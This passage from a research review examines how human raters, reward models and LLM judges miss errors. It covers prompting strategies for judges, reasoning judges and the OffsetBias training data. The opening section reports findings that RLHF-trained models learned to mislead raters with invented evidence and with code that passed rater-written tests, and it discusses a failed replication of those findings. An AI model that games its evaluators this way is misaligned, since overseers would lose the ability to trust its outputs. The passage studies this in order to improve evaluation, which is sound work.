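| Task and source of reward | Wrong verdicts: before | Wrong verdicts: after | Wrong outputs accepted: before | Wrong outputs accepted: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
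| Reading, votes from Chatbot Arena | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3 | 45.7 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Human approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points in the three settings, while the models' correctness hardly changed. In the first setting, raters ended up less accurate than random guessing.

Less effort does not explain the change. Raters used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after, and they spent slightly longer on the later programs. A correct verdict on the reading task paid $3, twice as much as a wrong one.

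After training, the reading model's invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments were more consistent. One rater accepted a wrong answer because the "statement and statistics" seemed to support it. The programs became harder to read, so raters relied on tests. Some faulty programs passed every test a rater wrote, even when they failed more of the benchmark's tests than the earlier version had.

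### A failed replication of the training result

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that bugs in the training set-up may have caused much of this effect. In their longer account, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they explain that the code cut each story to 482 tokens before passing it to the model, which left too little of the story to work out the answer to most questions. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward only how convincing an argument sounded.

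Chandna and colleagues reran the setting based on Chatbot Arena votes. With the original code, reward rose while accuracy fell somewhat, and the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time. They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model that could fit it, and had that model reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose along with reward.

The cut-off stories are only part of the explanation. When Chandna and colleagues cut the stories off again but kept the newer model and the reasoning, accuracy was much lower than with full stories, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. In the programming task, the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues did not retrain a model for that task.

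The original authors reply that such cuts are common in practice, and that the reward model was not given the story because real raters lack time to check long documents. The second point is weaker than it sounds, since a rater with three minutes can still look up a quotation, and this reward model could not. Their paper mentioned neither restriction.

The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but it has less bearing on how people judged the resulting outputs. In the reading task, the raters had the full passage and still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study.

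### Separating the causes of missed errors

Lack of time probably caused some of the errors in the reading task. A passage of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,800 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. The people who set the correct answers had no time limit, so the questions were answerable. But Wen, Zhong and colleagues did not test raters with more time, so we can't tell from their study how many errors the limit caused. Hosking and colleagues' raters also worked quickly. They were paid £0.60 per pair to mark errors, and the median worker earned over £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes to check two responses for every kind of error.

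More time does not help a rater who lacks the necessary knowledge. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors reviewed code with deliberately planted bugs. They spent a median of 50 minutes on each task, yet caught far fewer bugs than language models did. They knew Python but sometimes didn't know the subject the code dealt with.

The crowd raters in Wu and Aji's study probably paid too little attention or gave too much credit for length. Lack of knowledge is a poor explanation, because Wu and Aji had left out maths and coding questions so that the general public could judge the answers, and nobody needs medical training to doubt the advice about ten cups of coffee. The experts, who took about two minutes per comparison, did better without specialist knowledge.

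Hosking and colleagues give the best evidence that raters take confidence as a sign of accuracy, because they changed the tone while keeping the question the same. Wen, Zhong and colleagues' example of the invented statistics also supports this, but their trained models changed in other ways too.

Discarding the ratings that people are least confident in would be unlikely to remove many of their mistakes. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people rated the logic of online comments and how confident they were in each rating. Their confidence depended little on whether a comment contained a fallacy.

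The remaining cause is that raters are asked a vague question. If they are free to decide what "better" means, they can reasonably prefer a detailed answer with a small error. Hosking and colleagues found that raters' overall scores followed the marked errors more closely when the raters themselves had checked for those errors first, so the wording of the task can direct their attention to accuracy.

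A precise question is not enough to make human raters catch errors. Hosking and colleagues asked crowd raters whether each response was factually incorrect and told them to use Wikipedia or Google, but the raters missed most of the errors that the researchers found. A separate accuracy question did not help the crowd in Wu and Aji's study either, and raters still made mistakes when Wen, Zhong and colleagues asked them only about correctness. For GPT-4 in Wu and Aji's study, however, the vague question was a large part of the problem, because GPT-4 ranked the responses better once it scored accuracy separately.

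None of the three studies varied time, knowledge and the question independently. Giving comparable raters 3 or 30 minutes, with and without subject training, would show how much each factor matters.

### Why people notice an off-task response more easily

The two experts who checked LLMBar's adversarial pairs agreed on 95% of them, partly because they only had to decide which response better followed the instruction. They did not need to know whether every statement in either response was true.

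Crowd workers can also recognize a response to the wrong prompt, at least in easy cases. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes replaced a response with one that the same model had written for another prompt. Workers rated the replacement below the other response over 97% of the time, though the same kind of rater missed most factual errors. These distractors were much more obvious than LLMBar's, because nobody had chosen the other prompt for its similarity to the original.

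Factual errors are hard to notice because the prompt doesn't indicate which claims to doubt, and a confident tone makes raters less likely to doubt them. Broken constraints are easier to notice because the prompt states the requirement, but raters still have to check it, and IF-RewardBench's annotators missed some violations.

Raters in the attention check also did not judge the two failures separately. They marked the off-task responses as factually wrong more often, even though pairing a response with a different prompt does not make it less true. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a general impression first and let it influence every mark. The same habit would help a polished response with a false claim, because a good first impression makes an error seem less likely.

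The contractors who reviewed code missed planted bugs even though they had relevant skills and nearly an hour per task. Expertise helps with factual errors only when it covers the fact in question, so we can't conclude from LLMBar that experts are reliable and crowds are not.

### How the preference reaches reward models and judges

The training loss for reward models turns raters' habits into scores. Suppose that two responses differ only in some feature, such as a list, and that raters choose the one with the feature in a share f of cases. The average loss is lowest when σ(b) = f, where b is the bonus that the model gives for the feature. Solving for b gives

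b = ln(f/(1 − f)).

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured such shares in 2,500 pairs from the data behind several Skywork reward models. When only one response had list-style formatting, it was chosen in 65.5% of cases, which corresponds to a bonus of 0.64. For technical jargon, the share was 54.4%, and the bonus would be 0.18.

Even the smaller bonus decides every comparison in which nothing else differs, so a slight tendency in the labels can become a consistent preference in the model. If raters also overlook errors, the margin for correctness is small. Wu and Aji's crowd raters gave a correct answer an expected score of 59% against one with major errors, which would give a margin of only 0.38. A reward model that learned both tendencies and added their effects would score a wrong answer with a list 0.26 above a correct answer without one. This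 is only an illustration, since real responses differ in many features at once and the two figures come from different data.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tested four reward models trained on the full collection. They used the double-rewrite method from *RATE* to produce pairs that differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, three people chose a response in each of 100 pairs, and the majority choice counted.

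The models preferred lists about as much as people did. On jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. In the training data, people had chosen the response with more jargon slightly more than half the time, but they favored jargon less when it was the main difference between two responses. Jargon may accompany knowledgeable answers in ordinary data, so a model can learn to reward the jargon instead of the knowledge.

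These results are consistent with rater bias passing into reward models, but they do not prove it. The reward models may have acquired some of their preferences before they were trained on any human choices. Also, not all the labels record ordinary human choices, because the collection includes the crafted pairs of OffsetBias.

Retraining provides more direct evidence. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the rejected response had one of the unwanted features, and the average gap between how often models and people preferred those features fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Labels can therefore change the models' preferences, although the result does not show that labels caused them originally.

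For general-purpose LLM judges, the evidence is weaker still, because developers rarely publish the preference data used to train them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet favored the flattering response in about 75% to 85% of Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs, compared with about half for people. In *Judging the Judges*, two annotators preferred the Markdown version in 57% of their 60 verdicts, and four of five LLM judges preferred it 17 to 40 percentage points more often. Training on human choices could make judges' preferences stronger than people's by the same mechanism as in reward models, but so could other parts of training.

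Hosking and colleagues examined whether training on human feedback makes models more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose responses people rated as equally good. They call this finding preliminary because the models also differed in size and training data. If RLHF does have this effect, raters who trust confident responses would lead models to write more of the responses in which raters miss errors.

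### Giving raters critiques or evidence

One response to these limits is to have another model help raters. OpenAI trained CriticGPT to find faults in code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, contractors preferred its critiques to those written by other contractors, and it found many more of the planted bugs than contractors did. However, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that people working with CriticGPT did not outperform CriticGPT alone.

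Jain and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge whether single sentences from Gemini's responses were accurate, using their own online research. Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right 80.6%. A model that searched the web for evidence was right 87.7% of the time. On the 280 of 1,918 sentences where the model's confidence was low, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while the human majority's was 71.3%. Using the majority's verdicts on those sentences and the model's on the rest therefore raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

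Jain and colleagues then varied what raters saw on the 280 difficult sentences. Raters working alone were right 69.3% of the time. Showing them the model's search results and selected quotations raised this to 73.3%. Adding the model's reasoning and verdict did not reliably improve overall accuracy, because raters did better when the model was right but worse when it was wrong. A critique that sounds authoritative can mislead a rater in the same way as the response it criticises.

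Quotations avoided most of this problem. They save raters the work of searching but leave the decision to them. When the model's verdict was right, quotations raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with quotations and 61.5% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

Another round combined the model's confident verdicts with majority votes from raters who saw the quotations, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Some of these raters had taken part before, so practice may have contributed to the gain.

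In a later round, raters without help judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice, though the pace had also dropped from about 25 sentences an hour to an average of 13 across that round's experiments. Quotations no longer helped these raters on the difficult sentences, and showing them the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were alone.

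## Prompts that help a judge, and prompts that do not

A better prompt is the simplest remedy for a judge's mistakes, since it needs no training or human labels. Zeng and colleagues raised GPT-4's accuracy on LLMBar's adversarial pairs from 73.1% to 82.8% by changing the prompt. Most of the gain came from adding three written rules. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict undid about half of the gain from those rules. Judges that reason at length have since done better, most clearly on subtle errors.

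### What each strategy adds

With the plain prompt, the model reads the instruction and both responses and returns only its choice. The other strategies add text to this prompt or make extra calls to the same model.

| Strategy | Before the final call | Final call |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Nothing | Reads the plain prompt and three fixed rules, returns a choice |
| Explanation | Nothing | Reads the same, returns a brief explanation and then a choice |
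| Criteria | Reads the instruction, returns up to three questions | Reads the rules prompt and the questions, returns a choice |
| Reference | Reads the instruction, returns its own answer | Reads the rules prompt and that answer, returns a choice |
| Both orders | Reads the pair once in each order, returns two explained choices | Only if the choices differ: reads both explanations, returns a choice |
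| Discussion | Several judges with different roles comment in turn | Each judge reads the discussion and returns a choice |

The first rule puts carrying out the instruction ahead of helpfulness, accuracy and detail. The second is that a response should contain neither more nor less than the instruction asks for. The third is that the judge should be objective and ignore the order of the responses. Zeng and colleagues kept these rules in all the other strategies, so those strategies' scores show what each one adds to the rules.

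The model writes its criteria before it sees either response, so a polished distractor can't influence them. For the instruction "Give three tips for staying healthy", GPT-4 wrote three questions. They ask whether the response

1. gives exactly three tips,
2. gives tips that are relevant and good for health,
3. leaves out any advice beyond the three tips.

The third question comes from the second rule, which the prompt for writing criteria repeats. Only the second question could expose a false tip, and only if the judge knows that the tip is false.

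A reference answer can help a judge with distractors even when the judge wrote it. For example, a judge that has already answered the question about the cube with a number can compare the general formula with an answer of the right kind.

### Results for GPT-4 and ChatGPT

The table gives results on the adversarial pairs, in percent. Both-orders accuracy is calculated from the other two measures.

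| Strategy | GPT-4: average accuracy | GPT-4: positional agreement | GPT-4: both orders | ChatGPT: average accuracy | ChatGPT: positional agreement | ChatGPT: both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 73.1 | 89.0 | 68 | 32.0 | 53.9 | 9 |
| Rules | 80.8 | 91.0 | 76 | 30.6 | 61.3 | 11 |
| Rules, explanation | 76.6 | 87.6 | 70 | 33.2 | 53.0 | 10 |
| Rules, both orders | 80.1 | 96.0 | 78 | 33.3 | 80.1 | 23 |
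| Rules, discussion | 78.9 | 83.0 | 70 | 34.0 | 63.6 | 16 |
| Rules, criteria | 82.0 | 88.3 | 76 | 37.3 | 59.1 | 17 |
| Rules, reference | 82.6 | 88.0 | 77 | 31.7 | 57.7 | 11 |
| Rules, criteria, reference | 82.8 | 88.2 | 77 | 38.9 | 49.6 | 14 |

For GPT-4, the rules account for 7.7 of the 9.7 points gained. Criteria and a reference add two points to average accuracy, but they also make the verdicts less consistent, so both-orders accuracy hardly changes.

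The gain was largest on Neighbor, where the distractor answers a similar instruction. With rules, criteria and a reference, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 64.2% to 85.4%. On GPTOut, where the distractor answers the original instruction badly, its accuracy fell from 76.6% to 72.3%, a difference of only four verdicts out of 94.

ChatGPT's best score, 38.9%, is below chance, and the rules alone slightly lowered its accuracy. The adversarial filter put ChatGPT at a disadvantage, but LLaMA-2, which was not used in the filter, also stayed below chance, at 43.4%. A weak judge may be unable to follow a prompt's advice about what to look for. Adding one or two solved examples to the prompt made no clear difference to any of the models.

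### Why a written explanation did harm

Zeng and colleagues report that the explanations often showed an even stronger bias toward the response with better surface quality. The judge writes its explanation before choosing, and its choice tends to match the explanation. For instance, an explanation of the Catalonia pair could easily begin with how much more the long paragraph covers, and the judge would then naturally favor that paragraph.

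They saw something similar with requests for an unhelpful response. Explanations often ignored that part of the request and argued, correctly, that the other response was more helpful. With an explanation, accuracy on these requests fell from 80.5% to 51.7% for PaLM 2 and from 84.7% to 29.7% for the earlier release of ChatGPT. Accuracy rose for the later release of ChatGPT and for LLaMA-2, but both had started far below chance. This account is based on reading the explanations, and the paper does not report how many showed the bias.

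Explanations lowered both-orders accuracy on the adversarial pairs for all five models. LLaMA-2 dropped from 23% to 14% and PaLM 2 from 51% to 25%. The harm looks less widespread in average accuracy, where ChatGPT and LLaMA-2 gained two or three points. But their verdicts also became less consistent, which pulls a score below 50% upward.

Explanations were more useful when the wrong response contained a calculation error. In a separate test, two responses added the same two-digit numbers, one in base 10 and the other in base 9. When the instruction asked for base 10, an explanation raised GPT-4's accuracy from 63.9% to 84.3%. When it asked for base 9, accuracy was 21.3% without an explanation and 22.2% with one. GPT-4 apparently kept checking the sums in the more familiar base.

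Adding criteria and a self-written reference raised the base-9 score to 93.5%. This is surprising because Zeng and colleagues had chosen sums that GPT-4 got wrong unless it first saw many worked examples, so its own reference should often have been wrong too. The criteria may have produced most of the gain by reminding the judge to check each step in base 9, but Zeng and colleagues did not test the criteria and the reference separately on these sums.

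### Judging both orders and discussing the verdict

Part of the consistency gained from judging both orders is automatic. If the first two calls pick the same response, the procedure returns it whatever order the user supplied. Order can affect the verdict only when those calls disagree and the pair goes to a final call.

If the first two calls behave like the strategy with rules and an explanation, the published rates give a rough estimate of how often that final call is right. Under that assumption, GPT-4 disagreed with itself on 12.4% of the adversarial pairs and was right in both orders on 70.4%. The whole procedure was 80.1% accurate, so the final call must have been right on about 78% of the disputed pairs. For ChatGPT, the same calculation gives 50%, which is no better than chance. Its positional agreement rose from 53.0% to 80.1% while its accuracy barely changed, so the procedure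 mostly made ChatGPT's guesses more consistent.

Even a perfect final call could not have corrected the 17% of pairs on which GPT-4 was wrong in both orders.

Discussion among several judges did worse than the rules alone for GPT-4. The judges all used the same model, so their different roles did not give them different knowledge. *REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a later and much larger comparison, also found that discussion made verdicts less consistent. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement between the two orders of the responses, the average was 0.31 with discussion, 0.46 with rules alone and 0.87 with the both-orders procedure.

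Discussion can still expose an error that a single explanation misses. One instruction in that comparison asks for the most common word in a sentence, and a response gives "humans", with a count of two when the word appears only once. Llama 3 70B did not detect this error when it wrote one explanation but detected it during a two-round discussion. That procedure takes six calls per verdict and lowered average accuracy across the models tested.

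### The rule against giving more than the instruction asks

The second rule suits LLMBar, where many distractors are longer than the right answer, but it can penalise useful additions. If a user asks whether ibuprofen relieves headaches, a strict judge could mark down a response for adding a warning about stomach ulcers, although leaving the warning out may be the more serious fault. The rule is safe when an instruction sets an explicit limit, such as exactly three tips, but doubtful for an open question.

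The people who wrote this rule also labeled the benchmark's pairs, so a prompt that contains it gives the judge the standard they used to decide which response was better. That is fair if a developer wants judges to apply the same standard, but some of the 7.7-point gain may come from a clearer definition of the task rather than greater resistance to polish.

Liu, Shi and colleagues compared the rules prompt with the prompts of three widely used benchmarks, AlpacaEval, ArenaHard and WildBench, using GPT-4o as the judge. The rules prompt scored 84.5% on the adversarial pairs, while the others scored 70.2% to 78.8%. On 200 MT-Bench pairs, which experts had labelled by general preference, the rules prompt scored lower than the others, at 79.8% compared with 83.2% to 84.0%.

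The rules prompt also scored highest on InstruSum, a set of summaries written to a specific requirement, at 81.3%, compared with 73.7% to 76.5% for the other three prompts. This means its advantage extends to at least one dataset that Zeng and colleagues did not label. The four prompts differ in many ways besides the rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the second rule.

### Which gains held across 25 models

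Liu, Shi and colleagues ran 15 judging procedures on 25 open models. The table shows the average accuracy across the models, in percent, for ten of the procedures. The baseline was the rules prompt, so any gain is relative to a prompt that already includes the rules.

| Procedure | LLMBar adversarial | MT-Bench | InstruSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 53.5 | 70.7 | 66.0 |
| Separate analysis of each response, then comparison | 61.8 | 69.7 | 63.8 |
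| Criteria and own reference | 58.3 | 70.0 | 65.6 |
| Reference by GPT-4o | 58.0 | 70.1 | 66.0 |
| Own reference | 57.5 | 69.4 | 65.2 |
| Criteria | 56.2 | 70.7 | 65.7 |
| Both orders | 54.4 | 70.8 | 66.2 |
| Discussion, one round | 53.9 | 66.2 | 61.6 |
| Explanation | 53.6 | 70.2 | 64.9 |
| Fixed aspects, judged one at a time | 42.3 | 72.5 | 62.3 |

Criteria and references again helped with distractors, but explanations still did not. Criteria and references also added one to two points on LLMBar's natural pairs but did not improve results on MT-Bench or InstruSum. No procedure significantly raised accuracy on InstruSum, and only judging fixed aspects did so on MT-Bench. The paper reports that seven procedures were significantly better than the rules prompt on average across four datasets, but two of those datasets are LLMBar's own natural and adversarial sets.

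The last row shows that criteria have to fit the instruction. The judge assesses general aspects such as accuracy and fluency, then combines the results. This procedure produced the best agreement with people on MT-Bench but lost 11 points on the adversarial pairs, where a distractor can earn credit on several aspects without doing the task.

Analysing each response separately was the most effective procedure against distractors, while an explanation comparing the two gave no benefit on average. When the judge describes a one-line answer alone, it isn't comparing that answer with a longer one that makes it look thin. In 2023, GPT-4 gained almost nothing from scoring LLMBar's responses separately, but that test asked only for a score, not an analysis. Separate analysis also worked best with weak models. For the ten strongest, combining criteria with a reference was better.

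The best procedure for each model raised adversarial accuracy by 18.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 4.7 for Llama 3.1 405B and 0.2 for Llama 2 7B. Models of middling ability gained the most. These figures are somewhat too high because each is the best of 14 alternatives, chosen after seeing the results.

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of procedure. Model averages across all datasets and procedures ranged from 50.3% to 84.2%, while procedure averages across models ranged from 60.8% to 67.9%. A developer who can afford a stronger judge will usually gain more from it than from a better prompt.

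### Judges that reason at length

The explanations in these experiments were short and came from models with no special training in reasoning. Developers now train models to work through a problem before answering, and this reasoning can run to thousands of words. OpenAI's o1-mini was an early sign that such reasoning might change the result. With only the rules prompt, it scored 88.6% on the adversarial pairs, the highest of the 38 LLM judges that Liu, Shi and colleagues tested with that prompt.

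A fairer test is to switch reasoning on and off in the same model. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues did this with three small Qwen 3 models in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), and Subramanian did it with Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-5.6 in *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026). The table gives average accuracy in percent. For the Qwen 3 models, the distractor test is RewardBench's Chat Hard category and the error test is its Reasoning category. For the other two models, the distractor test is all 419 LLMBar pairs and the error test is JudgeBench.

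| Judge | Distractors: without reasoning | Distractors: with reasoning | Errors: without reasoning | Errors: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 44.5 | 46.6 | 51.5 | 70.3 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 46.6 | 60.1 | 65.8 | 86.9 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 60.1 | 78.8 | 77.1 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 67.3 | 84.7 | 65.6 | 84.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | 87.8 | 89.6 | 84.4 | 93.1 |

On distractors, none of these models shows the harm seen in 2023. The three larger Qwen models gained 13 to 19 points. GPT-5.6 gained 1.8 points, or about eight pairs, which could be chance. It already rejected most distractors without reasoning, and some of its remaining errors may involve debatable labels, such as the one for the nickname. The results for adversarial pairs are not given separately, but these pairs make up 70% of Chat Hard and 76% of LLMBar, so a large loss on them would probably have shown in the overall scores.

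For subtle errors, reasoning helped every model substantially. It removed more than half of GPT-5.6's errors on JudgeBench, compared with about a seventh on LLMBar. This agrees with GPT-4's improvement on base-10 sums in 2023. The scores on RewardBench's Reasoning category deserve some caution, because the format of the final result can reveal the right answer to its maths problems. JudgeBench does not have that weakness, and Qwen3.5-4B gained 18 points there, though Subramanian tested the model's reasoning mode in only one order.

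Reasoning also improved accuracy more for the computation it used than most additions to the prompt did. On Chat Hard, it raised the accuracy of Qwen 3 4B by 18.7 points with 1.9 times the computation. Seven solved examples added 9.3 points with 7.2 times the computation. A rubric added 8.8 points and a reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet added 10.3, each with less than 1.5 times the computation.

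Surface quality still influences judges that reason. When Jayarao and colleagues had another model lengthen the worse responses in Chat Hard, Qwen 3 4B kept its verdict on 72% of pairs when it reasoned and 59% when it did not. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reasoning models were more robust than ordinary ones on factual content but tended to prefer the later option. Inserting a phrase like "wait, let me think about it" between the options strengthened that preference.

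### Matching the prompt to the failure

Some judges cannot reason in writing, which makes it easier to see what criteria and references contribute. Subramanian tested 14 decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without generating text. In one set-up, the models marked each response against a checklist, part of which Claude Haiku 5.5 had written for that prompt. In another, they checked whether a response's final answer agreed with a reference from GPT-5.6. The table shows accuracy in percent for five of the models.

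| Judge | LLMBar: plain | LLMBar: checklist | JudgeBench: plain | JudgeBench: checklist | JudgeBench: reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DReX-Max | 88.3 | 87.8 | 83.7 | 80.6 | 91.0 |
| pplx-flash 1.2 | 75.2 | 85.0 | 70.0 | 72.3 | 91.4 |
| Kev-4B | 71.8 | 81.1 | 66.6 | 68.3 | 88.0 |
| Clef-flash | 70.4 | 78.5 | 68.0 | 67.7 | 82.0 |
| Clef | 64.0 | 81.1 | 76.0 | 77.4 | 91.0 |

The checklist raised the scores of the four weaker judges by 8 to 17 points on LLMBar but by no more than about two points on JudgeBench. Marking each response separately may have contributed to the gain, as it did in the larger comparison of procedures. The reference raised all five judges' scores on JudgeBench by 7 to 21 points. DReX-Max, which did well on LLMBar without help, gained nothing from the checklist but benefited from the reference.

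References suit questions with one correct final answer. On RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of four responses, the same reference-based method lowered DReX-Max's accuracy from 87.0% to 81.8%, probably because many of those prompts allow several good answers. Any mistake in the reference also carries over into the judgment, since the judge only checks for agreement.

A question such as "Does the response name an event of that day?" is enough to catch a distractor like the Catalonia paragraph, and a judge can write that question from the instruction alone. For the answer about ibuprofen, a prompt could include a criterion to check how the drug works, and reasoning could help the judge recall or apply what it knows. But a judge that has never learned that ibuprofen reduces prostaglandins needs a sound reference from a person or a better-informed model.

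## Training judges on flawed pairs and correcting for the errors that remain

A prompt can tell a judge to look for errors, but it doesn't change the model. Training the model on pairs in which the more polished response is wrong might make it look for errors without being prompted. Even the best-trained judges make mistakes, so anyone who publishes their scores may also need to measure how often they err and correct the scores accordingly.

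### How OffsetBias makes its wrong responses

Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, assumed that judges pick up their biases from training data and that counter-examples could offset them. They built 8,504 pairs, each with an instruction, a good response and a rejected response that looks better than it is. At first they asked GPT-4 for wrong answers that would exploit a particular bias, but it could not reliably make them difficult enough. Asking for a particular kind of error worked better.

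For 3,062 of the pairs, they adapted the GPTInst recipe from LLMBar. GPT-4 answers an altered version of the instruction, while a weaker model or the source dataset supplies the answer to the original. In one pair, the original instruction is to list ten things people can do to conserve energy, and the accepted response is a plain list. The rejected response is longer because it lists ten ways to save water and explains each one, and like the accepted response, it recommends shorter showers.

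For the other 5,442 pairs, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus answered the original instruction but made a deliberate error. The prompts asked for a false fact, an incomplete answer, irrelevant material, a missing part or a slight departure from the instruction. The results include subtle-error responses, such as one claiming that an online store needs a physical shop first, and distractor responses, such as one that only describes lighthouses when it should explain the metaphor "He was a beacon of hope."

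The prompt for missing parts also leans toward distractors. In its worked example, the response to "Describe a type of bird" describes birds in general without choosing one type. This omission is much easier to notice than a missing warning about stomach ulcers, so these pairs may teach a judge little about missing qualifications.

GPT-4 then checked that each wrong answer was really wrong, so the labels depend on its judgment. Park and colleagues also dropped every pair that both GPT-3.5 and a judge trained on ordinary preferences got right. Together, the two steps removed about 60% of the candidates.

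### Six biases and the scores on them

Park and colleagues collected cases in which existing judges had failed and looked for patterns in the responses those judges preferred. The resulting test, EvalBiasBench, has 80 pairs covering six biases, including preferences for length and for concrete detail. In one pair on concrete detail, the question is whether exercise is good for mental health. The wrong response cites a 2019 study and a figure of 200 minutes a week, then claims that exercise can cure the symptoms.

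The other four are less obvious:

- Empty reference: the instruction refers to text that the user never supplied. In sample code from NCSOFT's *OffsetBias* repository, the whole instruction is "explain like im 5". The better response asks what to explain, while the other explains a study of prostate cancer in mice.
- Content continuation: a user might paste the opening of a story and ask for its spelling to be corrected, and the wrong response writes the next paragraph.
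- Nested instruction: a user might ask for a French translation of "What is the capital of Spain?", and the wrong response is "Madrid".
- Familiar knowledge: the wrong response explains something better known than what the user asked about, as in LLMBar's pair about "smaller fish to fry".

They also considered biases toward bullet points, a friendly tone and words repeated from the instruction, but rejected all three because most of the judges they tried did not lose accuracy. Later tests found a strong preference for formatting, mostly in reward models, so a bias that one set of judges lacks can still affect another.

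The table shows average accuracy in percent. The second column is for Llama-3-8B-Instruct as released. The third is for the same model trained on about 268,600 items from existing preference datasets, and the fourth is for the model trained on those items plus the OffsetBias pairs, which make up 3% of the enlarged training set.

| Bias (number of pairs) | Untrained | Ordinary data | With OffsetBias | GPT-4o |
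|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (17) | 23.5 | 76.5 | 85.3 | 91.2 |
| Concreteness (14) | 53.6 | 92.9 | 100.0 | 92.9 |
| Empty reference (13) | 61.5 | 34.6 | 92.3 | 50.0 |
| Content continuation (12) | 79.2 | 83.3 | 95.8 | 100.0 |
| Nested instruction (12) | 41.7 | 29.2 | 50.0 | 91.7 |
| Familiar knowledge (12) | 58.3 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 95.8 |
| All (80) | 51.2 | 66.3 | 85.0 | 86.9 |

Training on ordinary preference data made the judge worse on empty references and nested instructions. One possible reason is that responses that ask the user a question are rarely preferred in such data.

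Adding OffsetBias produced a net gain of 30 correct verdicts out of 160, or almost 19 percentage points. Fifteen of those 30 came from the 13 pairs on empty references, so the improvement is less broad than it looks.

On nested instructions, the trained judge gave 12 correct verdicts out of 24 (50.0%), only two more than the untrained model. Neither recipe deliberately produces a request with a second request inside it, which may explain the weak result. However, a reward model trained with the same pairs improved from 7 to 10 correct out of 12, so the pairs can help with this bias. It fell from 11 to 7 on familiar knowledge. With so few pairs for each bias, differences of this size are hard to interpret.

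### Whether training and test share a recipe

Park and colleagues wrote both the training data and EvalBiasBench, after studying judges' errors on LLMBar. They used a method from LLMBar to make the training data, so improvement on LLMBar comes partly from practice on the same kind of question. On GPTInst, the subset whose method they used, accuracy rose from 73.4% to 91.8%. On GPTOut, where the distractor answers the original instruction badly, accuracy rose from 59.6% to 60.6%, a difference of one verdict.

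A judge trained on OffsetBias might learn to reject GPT-4's prose, because GPT-4 wrote nearly 88% of the rejected responses in the dataset. The GPTOut result is evidence against this, since GPT-4 also wrote the distractors in GPTOut and a judge that had learned to reject its prose should have improved there.

Park and colleagues trained further versions, each without one kind of pair. The table gives average accuracy in percent on all of LLMBar, on MT-Bench's ordinary comparisons, and on HHH-Alignment, a set of pairs on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The first row is calculated from their results for separate subsets.

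| Training data | LLMBar | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference data | 69.1 | 84.6 | 76.2 |
| With off-topic pairs | 77.6 | 83.3 | 77.1 |
| With erroneous pairs | 67.2 | 88.5 | 80.1 |
| With both | 81.4 | 88.7 | 80.5 |

Training on off-topic pairs improved accuracy on LLMBar but hardly at all on HHH-Alignment or MT-Bench, so a judge trained against distractors didn't become much better at ordinary comparisons. Training on erroneous pairs slightly lowered accuracy on LLMBar and raised it by about four points on each of the other two sets. The table can't show how well either kind of training works against subtle errors, because neither HHH-Alignment nor MT-Bench isolates them.

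The reward model's results give some evidence on that. On RewardBench, its accuracy rose from 86.4% to 90.6% in the Reasoning category, which covers maths and code, and from 65.1% to 80.7% in Chat Hard, which consists mostly of LLMBar pairs. Accuracy in the easier Chat category fell from 99.4% to 97.2%, a loss of about eight pairs. A small loss is unsurprising because the rejected responses in OffsetBias tend to be longer than the accepted ones, unlike those in most preference data. Park and colleagues warn that their collection introduces a bias in the opposite direction and should only supplement other data.

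### Changing the weights of existing pairs

Researchers can change how much each existing pair counts in training instead of writing new pairs. *Patterning in Practice*, published in September 2026, applies this method to a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, using 74,508 training pairs from the Skywork collection. The aim was to raise accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, in which the wrong response is more elaborate than the correct one.

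The method starts from the trained model and samples many slightly altered copies of it. For each copy, it records the loss on every training pair and on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons. The *susceptibility* of comparison set i to training pair j is

χᵢⱼ = −Cov(φᵢ, ℓⱼ − L),

where φᵢ is the loss on set i, ℓⱼ the loss on pair j and L the average loss over all training pairs. If copies that do unusually well on pair j also tend to do well on Hard, the covariance is positive and χ is negative. Giving pair j more weight should then lower the loss on Hard.

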